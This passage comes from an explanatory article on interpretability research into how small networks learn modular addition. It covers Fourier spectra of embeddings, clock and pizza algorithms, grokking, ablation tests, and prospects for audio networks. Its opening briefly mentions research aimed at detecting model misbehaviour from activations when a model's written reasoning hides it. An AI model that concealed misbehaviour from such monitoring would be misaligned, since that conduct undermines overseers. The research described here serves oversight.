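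Some of the largest research teams have turned to more limited goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test directly. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand networks' mechanisms. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work within about 18 months, partly because of a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models. One of its aims is to detect misbehaviour from a model's activations when the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal it.

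## When frequency analysis of weights recovers an algorithm: modular addition

In one well-studied case, researchers started with a Fourier analysis of a network's first-layer weights and arrived at a tested account of its whole computation. The task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P. If P = 113, adding 100 and 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Hours on a clock add the same way with P = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

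In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. The network takes two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

Each number enters the network as a list of 113 values, with a 1 at the number's own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the first-layer weights selects that number's 128 weights, which are its embedding. The 113-by-128 table of embeddings is therefore the first-layer weight matrix.

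### Waves across the input numbers

A plot of one row, such as the 128 weights for the number 7, has no visible pattern, because the columns, like hidden units, are in arbitrary order. The rows do have an order, from 0 to 112, so one can analyse the 113 values in each column like a waveform, with the input number in place of time.

To the eye, a column looks like noise too. A cosine with 52 cycles over the 113 numbers starts with 1, −0.97, 0.88 and −0.73, so it jumps at every step, and each column mixes waves of several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues therefore took the Fourier transform down the columns:

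Fₖ = Σₙ e(n) e^(−2πikn/113)

Here e(n) is the embedding of the number n, and k counts the cycles over the whole range. The length of the vector Fₖ gives the strength of frequency k across all 128 columns together. Neither the arbitrary order of the columns nor a rotation of them affects this length.

Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, which chance can't explain. In a table of random weights, each strength would combine 256 independent numbers (a cosine and a sine part for each column), so the 56 strengths would typically differ from their average by only about 4%.

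Later parts of the network make significant use of five of the six frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The sixth is visible in the weights but plays little part in the output. The five-sample average discussed earlier would have hidden most of the useful frequencies, because it would shrink the peak at every key frequency except k = 14 to less than a quarter of its height.

### From waves to a sum

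A cosine and a sine of the same frequency place each number on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The embedding contains the cosines and sines of the angles rather than the angles themselves, but two identities are enough to combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

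sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity compares the result with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

If P is prime, this equals 1 when c is the right answer and is lower for every other c.

Take P = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each step on the circle is 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has the cosine −0.90 and the sine 0.43, and the number 6 has the cosine 0.62 and the sine −0.78. The first two identities give −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 lies on the circle. The third identity gives these scores:

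| Candidate c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but adding the second widens that answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.6. With P = 113, a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. If the five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

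### Checking the account inside the network

The spectrum of the embeddings only suggests this algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues also looked for the later steps. They multiplied out the weights between the hidden units and the output scores and found that ten directions account for almost the whole resulting matrix, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency w. Projecting the hidden activations onto these directions gave approximately cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with just one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activation.

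They then intervened. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The larger ablations had these effects:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden activations | 0.00000012 |
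| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Uniform guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. The improvements in the second and third rows suggest that everything outside the key frequencies interfered mildly. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a similar sufficiency test on a two-layer model that also has to handle variables. When run on its own, the part of the second layer that performs the addition was right for 99.94% of pairs of constants.

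### What happens during training

The network shows "grokking", a sudden improvement on new inputs long after it has memorised the training examples. Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to follow what changed between memorisation and this improvement. They computed a restricted loss, keeping only those frequencies in the scores, and an excluded loss on the training pairs, with those frequencies removed. They also tracked the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient of the spectrum, which is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a few dominate.

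Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs. The training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so it was not relying on the key frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, the training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the trigonometric method. The test loss dropped only in the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. The Gini coefficient also rose sharply in that phase, so a weight plot from the middle of training would have been much less clear, although the method was already taking shape. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

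Which frequencies a network learns depends largely on chance. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network with 512 hidden units and P = 23. Each unit has 23 first-layer weights for the input numbers, and after training these follow a single cosine almost perfectly. For a simplified version of the network, He and colleagues prove that the frequencies within a unit compete, and that the one that starts out strongest and has the best-matched phases in the two layers comes to dominate. Different random starts should therefore give different frequencies. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found this in 151 transformers trained from different random starts, whose key frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values.

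### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks with the same kind of embeddings can process them differently. The paper compared two transformers trained with P = 59. One had ordinary attention, as in the earlier work, and the other had constant attention, which adds its inputs in fixed proportions. Both models' embeddings placed the numbers on almost perfect circles.

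Zhong and colleagues call the method described so far the clock. It needs products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which ordinary attention can supply because its strength depends on the input. The other network uses a method they call the pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint gives half the combined angle. The hidden layer doubles the angle without multiplying its inputs, for example through the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Two ReLUs are enough for an absolute value, as in the boundary detector described earlier. The final score for c is approximately

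|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the inputs are. With P = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (1, 1) and (3, 6) both have the answer 2. The clock scores that answer 1 for both pairs, while the pizza scores it 1 for the first and 0.22 for the second. If two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

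Four tests separated the two networks:

- **Symmetry of the gradients.** The pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect. The clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the other.
- **Dependence on distance.** Zhong and colleagues compared the spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b with the spread over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the constant-attention network, whose scores therefore depended heavily on the difference, and 0.85 for the other.
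- **Isolating a circle.** They cut the embeddings down to one circle at a time. The constant-attention network then failed completely at certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.
- **Fitting the scores.** With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

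None of these tests uses the spectrum of the embeddings, which looks much the same for the pizza and clock algorithms. The researchers also varied the attention gradually from constant to ordinary and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock.

Zhong and colleagues had to leave many networks out of this comparison. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, so a few clean peaks are not typical even on this task. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

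### Are they different algorithms?

Yip and colleagues studied networks with constant attention and found that the pizza account was incomplete. In the network they analysed most closely, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the output scores, while the pizza formula explained 86%. Most units had a weak second frequency, twice their main one. This second frequency helps most when the two inputs lie nearly opposite each other, which is where the pizza algorithm fails. Zhong and colleagues had seen extra circles of this kind in the embeddings but judged that they contributed little to the predictions.

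Yip and colleagues also explained how the hidden layer doubles the angle. Each unit acts as one thin rectangle under a curve, and adding up the units approximates an integral whose exact value is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). They used this to compute a guaranteed bound on the layer's error from its weights, without trying every input. The bounds were loose, at 48% to 70% of the size of the correct result, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%.

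McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and fully connected networks all follow one scheme. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from several remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 with remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13 is 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, but each unit can still respond to a group of answers that lie close together on its own circle. The groups from several circles overlap only at the right answer. They predict that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of P, and their networks matched this.

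A network with one hidden layer and no separate embedding learns every possible frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a few, but they do not know why.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the related group of Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the weighted sums of all the hidden units that share a frequency. These sums formed the same disc of midpoints in Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks. The group then trained 703 networks of each design and found only small, though statistically significant, differences between the designs in where units respond most. The gradient and distance measures did not always distinguish the two designs.

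Their results make it doubtful that the two designs are as distinct as their names suggest. But a shared disc in the first layer does not mean that the outputs depend equally on a − b, and that dependence clearly differed between the two original networks. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends partly on how abstract the description is, and a description that covers every network gives less detail about what any one of them computes.

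### When the spectrum misleads

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, question how much one can infer from Fourier peaks. Language models trained on ordinary text have peaks in their number embeddings at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings and stayed at chance on the LSTM's, although the LSTM had the larger peak at period 10. Counts of how often each number occurs in the text have the same peaks.

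For example, suppose each number from 0 to 999 has a single weight, equal to 1 for odd numbers and −1 for even numbers, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The transform adds up the alternating part over all 1,000 numbers, so the peak at period 2 has about 11 times the power of a typical frequency. But the noise in any one weight is usually much larger than the alternating part, so the best cutoff tells odd from even only 54% of the time.

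Fu and colleagues include the work of Nanda and colleagues among the studies that drew this unreliable inference. The criticism is fair for a claim based only on the spectrum, but it does not weaken the evidence from the ablations, which directly tested whether the network needs the key frequencies.

The opposite error is to miss structure because the transform takes the numbers in the wrong order. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer to multiply modulo 113. In the usual numerical order, the spectrum of its embeddings is almost flat, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07, and earlier studies had concluded that such networks need all frequencies. Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms. A number's discrete logarithm is the power of a fixed base that equals that number modulo 113.

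With P = 7 and base 3, the powers from 0 to 5 give 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplication modulo 7 thus becomes addition of exponents modulo 6. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the network's spectrum had four clear peaks and a Gini coefficient of 0.58, and 496 of the 512 hidden units each responded mainly to one frequency, compared with none in the original order. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network relies on these four frequencies is weaker than for addition.

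### Which of these conditions audio networks meet

Nguyen found the right order because the structure of multiplication was already known. In modular addition, raising a by one and lowering b by one leaves the answer unchanged, and waves are the natural way to describe a task with this symmetry. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, so analyzing other tasks requires different tools.

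Audio networks partly meet this condition. A steady tone is still the same tone if it starts a little later, so the Fourier transform suits first-layer filters. But no known symmetry relates the samples of a recording to a label such as "violin". Without a formula for the right answer, researchers cannot derive the later steps and then look for them in the weights, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

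The finite set of inputs mattered just as much. With only 12,769 pairs, researchers can compute every activation for every possible input, so the fits and ablations cover every case. Recordings can vary in so many ways that any test covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Researchers can get closer to full coverage with synthesised notes that vary only in pitch, loudness and timbre, but their conclusions then hold only for such notes.

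The addition network's small size also helped, but less than one might expect. It has roughly 230,000 weights, far more than the 432-parameter recurrent network that ARC could not fully explain. Its regularity mattered more, and came partly from strong weight decay over thousands of epochs after the network had memorised its examples. Audio networks rarely train this way. Even with this regularity, the analysis took a great deal of manual work, according to Nanda and colleagues.

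A network that identifies musical keys might be the best audio candidate for the same approach. Transposing a piece up by a semitone moves its key one step around a cycle of 12, so the correct answers follow addition modulo 12. One could play the network the same synthesised passage in all 12 keys, record each hidden unit's activation and take the Fourier transform over the 12 values. Strong single frequencies would suggest that the network arranges the keys in a circle, and removing those frequencies would test whether it uses that arrangement. However, the sounds themselves do not form a closed cycle, because raising the passage by 12 semitones returns it to the same key but an octave higher.
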